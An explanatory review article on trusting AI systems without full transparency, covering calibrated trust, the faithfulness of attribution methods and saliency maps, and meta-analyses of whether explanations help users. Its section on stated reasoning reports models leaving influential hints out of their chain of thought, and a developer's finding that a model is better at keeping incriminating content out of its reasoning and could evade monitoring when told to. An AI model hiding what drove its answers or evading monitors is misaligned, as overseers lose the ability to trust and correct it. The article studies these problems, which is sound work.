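# Trusting AI systems without full transparency: explanations, calibrated trust and guarantees of behaviour

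## What do trust, transparency and a behavioural guarantee mean?

Trust in an AI system is the willingness to depend on it for a particular task, such as reading an X-ray or scoring a loan application. Engineers who study how people work with machines took up the subject decades ago, when their concern was autopilots and factory controllers, and philosophers, computer scientists and regulators have since taken it up too. The subject has become harder because developers mostly no longer write the rules by which a system decides. Instead, they train the system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until it produces the right outputs on a set of examples. The result is often a black box, a system that people can run but whose inner workings are hidden from them or beyond their understanding.

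A common view is that people must understand how an AI system works before they can trust it. Others hold that good evidence about what the system does can be enough, even if no one understands how it works.

### The claim that trust requires understanding

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, collected statements of the first view to argue against it. An editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, as he quotes it, said that for trust "opening up algorithms to interpretation is a necessary first step", and Google's published advice on AI practice described interpretability as crucial to trusting AI systems. Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen (2018), in *Machine Learning in Medicine*, listed algorithmic transparency among the things that medical AI must offer to earn the trust of patients and clinicians. NIST, the US standards institute, released draft principles for explainable AI in August 2020. According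 to the National Law Review, its position was that AI must be explainable if society is to understand, trust and adopt it. In its own announcement, NIST asked rhetorically why else anyone would trust an AI's decisions.

Some of these statements are weaker than they first look. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Union's expert group on AI called explicability "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust". But it also conceded that it isn't always possible to explain why a model produced a given output, and for black boxes it allowed other measures, including audits and open communication about what the system can do. Shen cites NIST for the claim that explainability is necessary to determine that a system is trustworthy. He is referring to Stanton and Jensen's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (2021), whose abstract lists explainability as one of several necessary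 characteristics, along with accuracy and reliability. They add that meeting such requirements won't by itself bring about wide adoption, because the user ultimately decides whether to trust the system. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023.

The view is common among researchers. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 discussed transparency and explainability, while only 23 discussed reliability and safety. Many of the 108 simply assumed that explaining a system would build trust in it, but the available experimental evidence did not always support this.

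"Trust requires understanding" can mean at least two things. It can mean that people will not depend on what they don't understand, which is a claim about psychology, or that nobody can establish that a system deserves trust without knowing how it works, which is a claim about evidence. Someone could hold one and reject the other. The NIST draft complicates this further because, according to ANSI (2021), the American standards body, it counted explainability as one of nine characteristics that define a trustworthy system. An unexplained system does not fully meet that definition however well it performs, and no experiment could show otherwise because the requirement is part of the definition.

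### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system for a particular task. Trustworthiness is how well the system will do that task, whatever anyone believes about it. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, such as accepting or rejecting it. Duenser and Douglas found that authors repeatedly used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. The distinction matters because a developer can raise either one without changing the other.

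The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on automation, especially Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in Automation*, on which much later work builds. They defined trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Other researchers had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of depending itself. Lee and See objected to treating trust as behaviour, because behaviour has other causes too. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A person may also have to rely on a system she trusts little, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer what people will do from a trust questionnaire,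 or how much they trusted a system from a log of their actions.

Part of this older work is hard to reconcile with the claim that understanding must come first. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely in practice, so people need trust because their understanding is incomplete. Duenser and Douglas report Reinhardt's related argument that transparency reduces the need for trust more than it creates trust, because it gives people more control and leaves them less uncertain.

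Understanding how a system works is still useful. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). They warn that trust can be fragile when it rests on only one of these and tends to be steadier when it rests on several. In their terms, the dispute about black boxes is over whether information about performance is a sufficient basis for trust when nobody can supply information about process.

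### Calibrated trust

Lee and See open with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. Pilots relied on the autopilot of an Airbus A320 as it flew the plane into the ground, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. A designer who simply tried to increase trust would therefore help the mill operators but make errors like the pilots' more likely.

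Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. More trust than that is overtrust, and less is distrust. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust". Spiegelhalter (2018), in *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, took the same lesson from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that organisations should not aim to increase trust.

Lee and See add two requirements beyond trust being right on average. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability; it is poor when a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether that trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. Suppose a radiologist uses X-ray software that is excellent on adults and bad on infants. If she trusts it moderately on everyone, her trust may match its average performance quite well, but she will trust it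 too little on adults and too much on infants.

A trusting temperament is also not the same as overtrust. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to each situation.

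### More trust without better decisions

An invented example shows how trust can rise while decisions get worse. A user answers 100 yes/no questions with advice from an AI system that is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Because the questions are yes/no, she is correct whenever she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. She first answers a set of 100 questions with the advice alone, then a comparable set in which each of the AI's answers comes with an explanation.

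| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Rejects a right answer (of 80) | 4 | 1 |
| Accepts a wrong answer (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Rejects a wrong answer (of 20) | 6 | 2 |
| Accepts the AI's answer (of 100) | 90 | 97 |
| Final decision correct (of 100) | 82 | 81 |

With explanations, she accepts 97 of the AI's answers, up from 90. Of the seven additional answers, three are right and four are wrong, so her correct decisions fall from 82 to 81. She would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer unread. The rise in acceptance therefore doesn't show that the explanations helped her.

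The table also shows how researchers can measure two kinds of error. Overreliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, measured as the share of wrong answers she accepts. Without explanations this was 14 out of 20, or 70%, and with them it rose to 90%. Underreliance is rejecting the output when it is right, and it fell from 4 out of 80, or 5%, to about 1%. The explanations therefore removed most of an error she rarely made and increased one she already made often. She also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the gap between how often she accepts each shrank from 25 percentage points to under 9.

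The total alone can hide this. Suppose her habits changed in the same way but the AI were right in 90 cases out of 100. Her correct decisions would rise from 88.5 to about 89.9 on average, although she would be no better at spotting a mistake. If the AI were right about 84% of the time, her total would stay the same. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who follow every recommendation from an accurate system will score well but are merely complying. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly.

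Another weakness of counting agreement is that a user who accepts a right answer may have already reached it on her own, in which case the advice changed nothing. To find out, an experimenter can ask for her answer first, then show her the AI's, then ask for a final decision. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used successive steps of this kind. The reviewers still found the field's measures fragmented, so two experiments that both report "appropriate reliance" may have measured different things.

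All of these measures need somebody who knows the right answers. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) gives the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. But the path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. Her trust in the tool matched its ability to pick the shorter path, but that doesn't settle whether she should have been choosing by length. Benk and Sokol conclude that calibration suits well-defined problems and that researchers have applied it far beyond them. This seems right, and it limits the 100-case arithmetic to tasks where the truth eventually comes out, as when a biopsy settles what a scan showed. Many consequential decisions are like this, though open-ended advice about a career or a lawsuit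 mostly isn't.

Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to the task. Lee and See cite studies in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust an interface. Pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. An explanation also adds material to the screen, so an experimenter who finds that it increased trust still has to show that it did so by informing people.

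### Transparent models, explanations and stated reasoning

Transparency is the degree to which people can see and understand how a system reaches its outputs. In ordinary discussion, people use the word for three rather different things.

A transparent model is one whose working a person can follow directly. For example, a lender's scorecard might award 20 points for a steady job, take off 15 for a missed payment and approve anyone above 60. This scorecard is transparent because an applicant could redo the sum by hand. Publishing the numbers inside a large neural network would not make it transparent, because hardly anyone could use them to follow how it works.

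An explanation is an account given to a person of why a system produced an output. For a black box, developers usually produce it afterwards, with a separate method that estimates which parts of the input mattered most. Shen gives the example of an image classifier for which such an analysis found that spoons counted towards the label "chocolate sauce". This is useful because it suggests that the classifier will go wrong on a spoon without sauce, but it is still only an estimate of what happens inside. Duenser and Douglas distinguish transparency, which reveals the actual operation of the system, from an explanation, which is a representation of it. They add that whoever receives the explanation has to trust the developer that the representation is accurate, a property called faithfulness.

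A language model's stated reasoning is different again, because it is itself an output of the black box. A chatbot asked why it recommended refusing a loan will produce a fluent paragraph about income and debts, and many current models generate a long stretch of working before they answer. Although the paragraph reads like a first-hand account, the model generates it in the same way as the recommendation, and nothing in its wording guarantees that it describes the computation behind the recommendation.

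### Behavioural guarantees and distribution shift

A behavioural guarantee is a claim about what a system will do, backed by tests or proof, with its conditions stated. "On adult chest X-rays from this hospital's scanners, this software misses no more than 3 fractures in 100" could be one if a large enough test supported it, but "This software is accurate" is not. The word "guarantee" may be too strong, because tests support only a claim about how often a system fails. Ruling out a failure requires a proof, and the result holds only under the proof's assumptions. Shen builds a formal account of trust on claims of this kind. In that account, a trust contract states precisely what a system is trusted to do, on which cases, and what counts as success. A behaviour certificate pairs a piece of evidence with the conclusion it supports.

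The conditions matter because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it is used on. Shen describes a common mistake with early medical models, in which developers trained a model on data from hospital A, saw it do well there, and concluded that it would do well at hospital B. Their evidence only supported a conclusion about hospital A. The same model can do worse at hospital B just because the mix of patients or the make of scanner is different.

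### Whose trust?

The same system can deserve trust for one person's purpose and not for another's, and people need different information about it depending on their role. The developer builds the system, can test it at will and can often look inside it. The professional user, such as a radiologist or loan officer, receives its output and decides what to do with it. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant, who may never learn that a system was involved. The regulator sets the conditions for others to use the system and checks whether they meet them. The public lives with the combined effects of many such systems and will never have the chance to examine or refuse most of them.

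## Do explanations describe what the system actually did?

An explanation can be clear and reasonable but unfaithful to what the system computed, and readers usually can't tell. Researchers test for faithfulness in different ways depending on how the explanation was produced.

### How software produces an explanation

Feature attribution divides the credit for a single output among the features of the input, such as the entries on a loan form. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, builds on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a group's gains among its members. Under this rule, a feature's credit is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

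Suppose a model estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. It outputs 0.2 for an applicant with neither a missed payment nor a new job, 0.5 with only a missed payment, 0.3 with only a new job, and 0.8 with both.

| Order of adding | Rise when A is added | Rise when B is added |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
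| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A gets a share of 0.4 and B a share of 0.2, which together account for the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8. On its own, A would raise the output by 0.3 and B by 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and Shapley's rule splits it equally between them. This equal split is a convention and need not correspond to anything in the model's computation. With 20 features there are over a million combinations to try, so software usually estimates the average.

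How to calculate the output "with neither" feature is a more consequential choice. Most models can't run with missing values, so the software has to fill them in, perhaps with those of an average applicant. Suppose it used the values of a typical refused applicant instead, and the outputs became 0.4 with neither feature, 0.5 with A and 0.7 with B. The output with both is still 0.8, because nothing is missing. The same arithmetic now gives A a share of 0.1 and B a share of 0.3. The model and the applicant haven't changed, but the new job has replaced the missed payment as the main reason in the explanation.

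Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of the disagreements between attribution methods to choices like this one. They report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet every one of a small set of reasonable requirements. In their view, which of two explanations is correct usually depends on which assumptions one prefers. But an applicant who asks why she was rejected will see only one list of reasons, probably with no mention of the assumptions behind it.

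For images, many explanation methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. They display the results as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map. Other methods cover parts of the image and check how the output changes, or fit a simple model that imitates the system on inputs similar to the one being explained.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "with £4,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Anyone who can run the model can check this by submitting the altered application. But Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, point out that there are always arbitrarily many counterfactuals. The income explanation may be true even if a different postcode would also have changed the decision,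 and the lender chooses which one the applicant hears about.

Software can also explain an output by retrieving similar examples, such as earlier scans that resemble the one on a radiologist's screen, along with their diagnoses. If the software measures similarity using features other than those the model responds to, the scans may look alike to the radiologist for reasons that played no part in the output.

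A language model's stated reasoning, often called its chain of thought, can affect its answer, unlike a heat map made afterwards. The model generates text piece by piece, and the reasoning it has already generated becomes part of the input for the answer. However, the answer doesn't necessarily depend on that reasoning.

All these explanations leave things out, and Mattioli and colleagues describe a trade-off between completeness and understandability. A test of faithfulness has to check whether anything that mattered was left out or made up.

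### Testing heat maps

Researchers testing an explanation, such as a heat map, seldom know exactly why the network gave its output, so they have no correct explanation to compare it with. Instead, they have mostly looked for signs that a method must be wrong.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known check. The researchers took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing learned was left. If a heat map shows what the network learned, it should change completely. Maps from plain gradients did change, as did those from Grad-CAM, which works from a late layer of the network. Maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

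A second check used a network trained to memorise images whose labels had been shuffled. The network could do no better than guess on new images, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit in a picture of a handwritten zero. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Outlines tend to fall on the objects people care about, so a doctor could easily take such a map as evidence that the network had used the right part of the image.

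Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one, gave a less clear result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, lost their relation to the original signs almost at once, a change that someone comparing the pictures by eye would have missed.

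Guided Backprop failed the original check but passed a later version, as did the plain gradient. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both methods highlighted that object. The original failure may therefore have been partly due to the images, because a map has little else to highlight when there is only one object. The paper still held that nobody should use a map that doesn't depend on the model. Passing the check doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the network's numbers and still misrepresent what they do.

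In a stricter test, called a deletion test, the experimenter removes the parts of the image that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than when parts are removed at random. In an insertion test, the experimenter starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied both tests to a model that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. It scored each deletion test by the area under the confidence curve, where a lower score means a more faithful map. When it blacked out the patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, against 0.355 for a random order. When it made the network ignore those patches altogether, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, against 0.512 for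 a random order. Grad-CAM therefore looked barely better than random in the first version of the test and much better in the second. This is likely a form of distribution shift, because the black squares were darker than anything in the test scans and confidence may have fallen simply because the picture was strange.

The study also shows that the ranking of methods depends on how one removes the patches, but the two best methods were so close that their order could easily be chance. The gap between the two versions of the test is better evidence of the problem. The model was right on only 57% of test scans, so the ranking may not carry over to stronger models. Most of the maps tailored to a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their scores differed substantially. A radiologist who judged the maps by whether they highlighted the lesion would have learned little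 about their faithfulness.

People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, producing almost any heat map they like while the prediction barely changes.

### Consistency instead of a correct answer

If there is no correct explanation to compare with, we can at least check whether explanations are consistent. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose two criteria and argue that an explanation should meet both before anyone relies on it.

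Explanation method robustness is a property of a single explanation method. If two cases, each an input together with its output, are within a small distance ε of each other, their explanations must be within a small distance δ. If the cases are far apart, their explanations must be too, at least with high probability, since different cases occasionally deserve the same explanation. Both conditions also apply to whole models, so similar models should get similar explanations and different models should get different ones.

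Explanatory robustness is judged across several explanation methods. Methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same case, and their explanations should differ when the cases or the models differ. The second condition is needed because methods can agree for a bad reason, such as when several heat maps all trace outlines.

Some well-known criticisms fit this scheme. A heat map that stays much the same when the network is scrambled gives similar explanations for very different models. Schuster and Boge also cite an experiment in which adding a constant to every input changed the heat maps from several methods but not the predictions, so near-identical cases got different explanations. They also report studies in which SHAP rarely agreed with LIME, which fits a simple imitation of the model near one case.

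The criteria are better at exposing bad explanations than at certifying good ones. A method could be consistently wrong, and the study acknowledges that consistency doesn't ensure correctness. The study is conceptual and leaves to later experiments how closely passing the criteria correlates with being correct. Somebody also has to choose ε and δ, and if they are set loosely enough, almost anything would pass. Requiring methods to agree is also a problem in cases like the loan example, where two settings of a single method ranked the reasons in opposite orders because they compared the applicant with different people. A developer should find that out before showing either list to anyone, but the disagreement doesn't prove that either list is a false description of the model.

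### Stated reasoning

The usual test for language models is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this with cues such as an answer attributed to an expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the reasoning never mentioned them. Models in 2023 produced step-by-step reasoning mainly when prompted to.

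Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length, but the reasoning these models write out can still omit what changed their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two such models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 models whose developers publish the weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, and another was a false statement that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential only if the answer changed to the one it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged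 the hint. Overall, the reasoning acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on model size and more on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for those about an earlier conversation.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. A different procedure, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. Even on this more generous count, about one influential hint in six went unacknowledged. The procedure ranked Qwen3.5-27B first at 98.9%, while the single judge had ranked it seventh at 68.3%. Young compared the two procedures with each other but not with human labels, so it isn't clear which is more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found, perhaps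 because Young's hints were more explicit. The results vary too much for any single number to describe how faithful a model's reasoning is.

The final answers that users see may mention the hint less often than the working does. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers are usually shorter and may leave out the hint along with most other things. Either way, a user who reads only the answer seldom learns that the hint played a part.

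Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test because reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They took reasoning that the test had classed as unfaithful and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. They also showed that the chance of at least one chain of reasoning mentioning the hint can rise steeply as a model generates more chains for the same question. For one small model and the professor hint, it came close to 90% with 16 chains.

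That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a user normally sees only one attempt. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of attempts, 16 independent attempts would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. For two other kinds of hint, more attempts hardly helped. An incomplete explanation is still different from a false one, and the difference matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the text plays any part in producing the answer. It matters less to someone reading the text to find out whether an outside opinion swayed the answer, because the text leaves out the information she needs.

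Reasoning can be incomplete and still help someone who is checking for misconduct. OpenAI measures this as monitorability, which is how well a second model can work out from the reasoning what the first one did or what influenced it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that monitorability is lower than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so, and that it saw no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text.

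The decline also appeared when nobody asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of it to shorter reasoning, which was empty or nearly empty more often than before. Much of the gap closed when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length, but in a few tests it remained. In one of these, on health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Yet Astra's final answers in that test cited the added material more often than its predecessor's did. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it had little to gain from reporting this result.

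Future systems may write out less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing each piece of text. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

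For now, if an explanation cites a hint as a reason for the answer, that is fairly good evidence that the hint played a part, but if it omits a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor played none.

### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes as well as the text it writes. Software can break these numbers down into internal features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. To test whether a feature matters, researchers turn it up or down while the model is running and watch the output, a procedure known as steering. If the output changes, the feature has a causal role, at least on the cases tested, and reading the model's text couldn't have shown this.

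Estimating a feature's effect with a shortcut such as SHAP is less dependable than testing it directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of steering them. The correlation between a feature's score and the size of its effect was between 0.26 and 0.28. The scores were somewhat informative, but they left most of the variation unexplained and did not reliably predict which way the output would move.

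Internal analysis can support the claim that a particular feature pushes a model towards refusing, but not yet the claim that nothing else does, because that would require a complete explanation of the model's computation. An assurance that a model never considers an applicant's ethnicity would also require a complete explanation.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* that an explanation of a black box can't be perfectly faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it doesn't know where. In one of her examples, two radically different predictions for an image came with very similar heat maps. She concluded that, for decisions about parole or credit, developers should build models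 that people can read directly, such as a lender's scorecard, instead of explaining black boxes.

This is a strong argument where such a model is available, but it has a limit, because someone who can read each rule may not be able to follow all the rules together. A person can check any line of a 600-line scorecard and still have no idea how it treats people in general. Mattioli and colleagues similarly argue that even where an accurate interpretable model exists, a complete explanation of it would usually be too much for a person to understand.

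The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Schuster and Boge describe opacity as something we accept in exchange for deep learning's impressive predictions. Rudin denied that this trade-off is necessary, and Mattioli and colleagues call it "often-claimed-yet-disputed". Whether accuracy suffers probably depends largely on the data. The entries on a loan form already mean something, so a short list of rules may capture most of what they can predict. But a single pixel means almost nothing by itself, and the systems that do best with images and ordinary language are large neural networks, which are opaque.

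For a particular decision, a developer can measure the difference in accuracy by fitting both kinds of model to the same data and comparing them on new cases. If the black box gets 85 in 100 right and the scorecard 84, the lender gives up one correct decision in 100 for a model that anyone can check. If the scorecard gets only 70 right, 15 more people in every 100 receive the wrong decision, and being able to see how it was reached may not make up for that.

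## Do explanations help people know when to rely on an AI system?

Developers often add explanations hoping that users who see the reasons for a recommendation can judge whether to follow it. Researchers have tested this by giving some people an AI system's answers alone and others the same answers with explanations, then comparing their decisions. On average, people who see explanations make slightly better decisions, but the gain is so small that flaws in the studies could account for it. In some experiments, people who saw explanations also accepted more of the system's mistakes.

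### Average effects on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). It averages results across experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In each experiment, people chose from a fixed set of answers, and separate groups received different kinds of help. The meta-analysis compared AI with explanations to no aid (4,589 participants) and to AI without explanations (7,706 participants).

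The effects are standardised mean differences, calculated by dividing the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means one group scored 5 points higher on average. The table also includes an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022).

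| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no aid | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | 85% |
| Explained AI against no aid | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | 57% |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

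The confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is, and I² is the share of the variation between results that is not due to chance. On the test with a standard deviation of 10 points, Haag's figures imply that AI with explanations raises scores by about 5 points compared with working alone, but by less than 1 point compared with seeing only the AI's answers. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who sees explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person who sees only the answers just 52 or 53 times in 100. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's answers.

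An average this close to zero can still include experiments in which explanations helped or hurt substantially. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. The results in Haag's larger collection were more consistent. Leaving out five outliers reduced I² from 50% to 15%, while the average stayed at about 0.10.

Even that small average may be too high. Haag rated each study for weaknesses that can distort results, such as not making clear how people were assigned to groups or removing eligible participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 in the studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, so the last figure is rough. Without those four, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, which includes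 no effect. In the comparison with no aid, however, the low-risk studies had the larger effect. The benefit of AI advice is therefore much better established than the benefit of explaining it.

The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attribution had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and differences of that size could easily be chance. Haag suggests, plausibly, that an explanation helps when its form suits the kind of thinking a task requires, but the meta-analysis didn't test this.

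These figures all measure total accuracy, which can rise without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Haag couldn't check how much the effect depended on the AI's accuracy, because too few studies reported the necessary figures or the figures varied too little. The small average gain may therefore come partly from people agreeing more often with systems that were usually right.

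### Effects on reported trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 (interval roughly 0.17 to 0.22) between a system's explainability and the trust its users reported. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in reported trust. The paper calls the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak on the scale the paper adopts. The relationship varied a good deal between studies (I² = 78%).

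The findings of Haag and those of Atf and Lewis can both be true, because they answer different questions. Most of the studies in Atf and Lewis measured trust with questionnaires, whereas Haag counted correct decisions. A higher trust rating doesn't show that a user decided any better, or even differently. The correlation also doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may be more willing to say they understand it.

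Trust can also depend mainly on who made the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the tool's data and calculations, but the account did little to change their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it, not a profit-seeking company.

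The evidence on doctors is thinner and more mixed. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found only ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five and did not change significantly in three. In the other two, it could rise or fall depending on how complex and coherent the explanation was. The reviewers judged all ten to have at least a moderate risk of bias, and they warned that more trust does not help when the advice is wrong.

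### People and AI together

Experiments have mostly found that a person and an AI system together do no better than whichever of them does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies, with and without explanations, and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A person who can tell when the system is wrong should be able to do better than either alone, because she would accept its good answers and replace its bad ones with her own.

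A newer meta-analysis, described in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), also finds a shortfall, this time of 0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. AI agents search for new studies, read them and update the averages, following a protocol that the researchers registered in advance. The interval overlaps with the earlier one, so this is not good evidence that the combinations have become worse. The agents work with very little human involvement, and they may have misread some studies.

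These results are compatible with Haag's finding that explained AI helps people who would otherwise have no aid. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the model's answers and explanations, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Accepting every answer from the model would have added another 12 percentage points to their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments that had reported benefits from explanations, and in nearly all of them the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping.

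In a setting like that, higher scores can't show whether people have learned when to disagree. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved performance where people were better than the AI at the task and reduced it where the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising wrong answers.

### Explanations when people and AI are equally accurate

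Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment in which always agreeing with the AI would not be the best strategy. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. The study had 1,626 participants and three tasks. Two involved deciding whether a review of a beer or a book was positive or negative, and the third used reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions.

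Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score (a percentage showing how sure it was), and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the software highlighted the words that had counted most towards the answer. No automatic method could produce sensible explanations for the law school questions, so one of the researchers used a test-preparation book to write a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Participants received 5 cents for each review they judged correctly and 30 cents for each law school question they answered correctly. Those judging reviews could also earn a bonus for scoring more than 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

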